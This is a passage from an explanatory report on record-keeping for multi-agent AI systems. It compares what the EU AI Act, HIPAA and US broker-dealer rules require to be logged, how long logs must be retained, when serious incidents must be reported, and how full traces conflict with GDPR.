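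The date when incident reporting becomes mandatory is less clear. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and the reporting duty, Article 73, is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists no rules for high-risk systems before December 2027. Providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until then, though the text does not settle the question.

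Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could therefore install a system in 2029 that has no compliant log, because the provider first sold it in 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It's unclear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, and many providers do this at least once a year.

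Medical devices may get a further exemption. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit several duties, including the provider's logging duties, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### What Article 12 requires

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must record events relevant to:

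- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database, and not for hospital or credit systems. The biometric logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

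A provider might therefore claim that five entries reading "operation completed" satisfy Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues for a much stricter interpretation, under which even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

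The purposes in Article 12 support a fairly strict interpretation, because a log that doesn't show whether the specialist agent received the kidney result is a poor way to identify risks. But the drafters explicitly required some input data for biometric systems, and a provider could argue that they would have done the same for other systems if they had wanted to. No court has settled the question, so a hospital that wants full inputs logged should require this in its contract.

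When a system contains parts from several companies, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. If another company supplied the reviewer agent, the provider could use this agreement to obtain the agent's logs.

Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. Once the EU formally recognises a *harmonised* standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft logging standard from Europe's standards bodies. It groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and has sections on storage, retention, log protection and privacy. The draft would require providers to keep reassessing which events to log. None of the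 draft's section headings concerns messages between agents or replay.

The draft European standard relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for some of its requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the consultation stage, so neither was finished. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, six months before the first logging duties apply.

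The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure to meet demand for AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the final vote if its consultation goes well, but comments are then deferred to the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, a hospital that points out a missing field during the consultation may not see it in the first edition.

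### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for multi-agent systems. The specialist agent's summary, for example, harmed the patient only because other agents acted on it.

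The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text of the reporting duty, gives these deadlines:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. This is sensible because diagnosis can take longer than the deadline, as METR's investigation did.

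The deadlines do little to speed up detection. If doctors attribute the patient's decline to her illness, nobody is aware of an incident and the 15-day reporting period doesn't start.

As the deployer, the hospital also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider can't be reached, for example because it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The hospital would then need enough information to write the report itself.

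After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The hospital's supplier could immediately replay the failed run in an isolated copy, but it should inform the authorities before experimenting with the live agent's instructions. This rule protects some of the state needed for replay, but only if the provider still has that state when the investigation starts.

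If the hospital's system is a medical device, Article 73 wouldn't apply to the overdose. Under the AI Act, providers of such devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and they report injuries under the EU's medical-device rules. Those rules set similar deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a similar arrangement for critical infrastructure and other sectors with equivalent rules. Counts of AI Act reports will therefore miss many cases in which AI harms patients.

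### A health rule and a finance rule already in force

American hospitals and brokers already have record-keeping duties that apply when they use AI agents, although regulators wrote the rules with people and conventional software in mind.

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the Security Rule's *audit-control standard* requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. Hospitals must also regularly review records of system activity.

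For the hospital run, a HIPAA audit log would typically show when the specialist agent's account opened the patient's laboratory results, which would help an engineer rule out a failed database query. But the rule exists to protect health information from misuse, and it doesn't specify what each log entry must contain. A hospital could probably comply without keeping the summary, the text sent to the model or the model's version. If all five agents shared one account, the log might not even show which of them opened the results.

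HIPAA requires hospitals to keep their security policies and certain other documents for six years, but it doesn't clearly apply this requirement to every raw audit log.

US broker-dealers have more specific duties under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. They must record the terms and times of each customer order. They must keep these records and their business communications for at least three years, and some other records for six. Communications include internal memos as well as messages to and from customers.

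Suppose a research agent at a brokerage misreads a company's accounts, and a trading agent then buys the shares for a customer. The firm must keep the order record and any message to the customer. It's less clear whether the research agent's message to the trading agent counts as an internal communication. Keeping it would be prudent, since a person who sent the same text to a colleague would have created a business record. To confirm the misreading, an engineer would need the accounts as the research agent received them, but the rules don't specifically require the firm to keep that copy.

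The brokerage rules guard more strongly against tampering. Firms must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that lets them recreate the original after any change.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, but this was guidance and created no new duty to keep full traces. The EU's Omnibus mentions agents only in a list of codes for the technologies a product assessor is qualified to examine. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but it adds no logging requirement.

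The table compares these duties with what an engineer needs for a diagnosis.

| Needed for diagnosis | EU AI Act | HIPAA Security Rule | US broker-dealer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's full input | Only some inputs, for biometric identification | Not specified | Not specified |
| Messages between agents | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly, as internal communications |
| Model version for each step | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
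| Human approvals | Only for biometric identification | Not specified | Some, for orders |
| State needed for replay | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Minimum retention | Six months | Unclear for raw logs | Three years for orders and communications |

An operator could therefore comply with all three sets of rules and still be unable to tell whether the specialist agent dropped the kidney result or never received it.

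Compliance may also be uneven. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. We can't tell from the legal texts how common this is, or whether logging duties speed up diagnosis. Nobody can measure the effect of the AI Act's logging rules until they apply. Hospitals have worked under HIPAA's audit-control standard for about two decades, but their experience mostly concerns improper access to records.

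### How long a log must last

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and Article 26 set the same minimum for providers and deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial law requires.

For diagnosis, the log has to outlast both the delay before anyone notices the failure and the investigation that follows:

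$$T_{\text{keep}} \ge T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{investigate}}$$

An operator should use the longest plausible value for each. In the Medicare case, the warning arrived 84 days after the access. A system that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record 54 days before the warning arrived. With six months of logs, the investigators would have had about 14 weeks before the record was deleted.

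A short retention period does less damage when a fault keeps recurring. Suppose the hospital system files 20 wrong orders a day, each for a different patient, for 84 days before anyone notices. A 30-day log still contains about 600 failed runs, enough to find the cause. But the fault has affected 1,680 patients, and the hospital can't use the log to identify the other 1,080. The log also loses 20 more failed runs each day of the investigation unless somebody stops the automatic deletion. Suspending deletion should therefore be one of a team's first steps after a serious report.

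Keeping records for six months may not be long enough for very rare faults. The fault in the earlier example corrupts 0.1% of 2,000 daily cases, and one wrong result in a hundred is reported. The chance that nobody has reported it is 55% after 30 days but less than 3% after 180. If the fault is ten times rarer, the chance after 180 days is 70%. By the time a report arrived, the hospital would probably have deleted the records of the first patients affected.

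Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The 50-step system described earlier produced about 10 gigabytes of inputs and outputs a day. At that rate, the full text would take up about 1.8 terabytes for six months and about 22 terabytes for six years, even without removing repeated text.

Operators shouldn't rely on the model provider's logs. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, the company kept logs of business customers' use for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse. Customers had no assurance of getting those logs for an investigation. Some customers can also arrange for the provider to retain nothing, which is an attractive option for medical data. A hospital's own log may then be the only record of what the model received.

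The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office responsible for certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and allows it to order companies to keep relevant data and documents. Such an order doesn't help if the company has already deleted them.

### Full traces and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits logging and retention. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, organisations may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, they may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Health data gets extra protection, and a full trace of the hospital run contains the patient's age, infection and kidney result, often copied into several agents' inputs.

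These rules still apply under the AI Act. Articles 19 and 26 make the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data-protection law, and the Omnibus confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions.

The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data when necessary to meet a legal obligation. But Article 12 is vaguely worded, and if it requires only "events", that obligation may not justify storing every word an agent received. The hospital may then need to give a data-protection authority a separate justification for keeping full inputs, but without them it may be unable to trace an overdose.

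The hospital has a good argument for keeping the inputs, provided it limits their use. It can say it keeps them to find errors that harm patients, and cite Chen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that outputs alone aren't enough. It can use the retention calculation to justify how long it keeps them. A hospital that keeps inputs for six months because its errors take up to four months to detect has a much stronger case than one that keeps them indefinitely in case they prove useful. For health data, it would also need one of the GDPR's specific grounds, such as providing care or ensuring its quality and safety under national law.

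The hospital could keep the times, agent names, model versions and approvals from each trace for several years, and delete the full text after six months unless the run is part of an investigation. Replacing patients' names with codes would limit who could identify them, though the records would still count as personal data. Removing the link to patients altogether would go too far, because the hospital couldn't then warn anyone who had received a wrong dose.

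Patients can ask an organisation to erase their data, but the GDPR makes exceptions where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A patient harmed by the overdose may well want the hospital to keep her trace, since it could be her best evidence.

Deletion can also conflict with the hash chains that protect a log from tampering, because nobody can check a record's hash once its text is gone. The hospital can avoid this by storing the patient's text separately and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain. The hospital can then delete the text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain.
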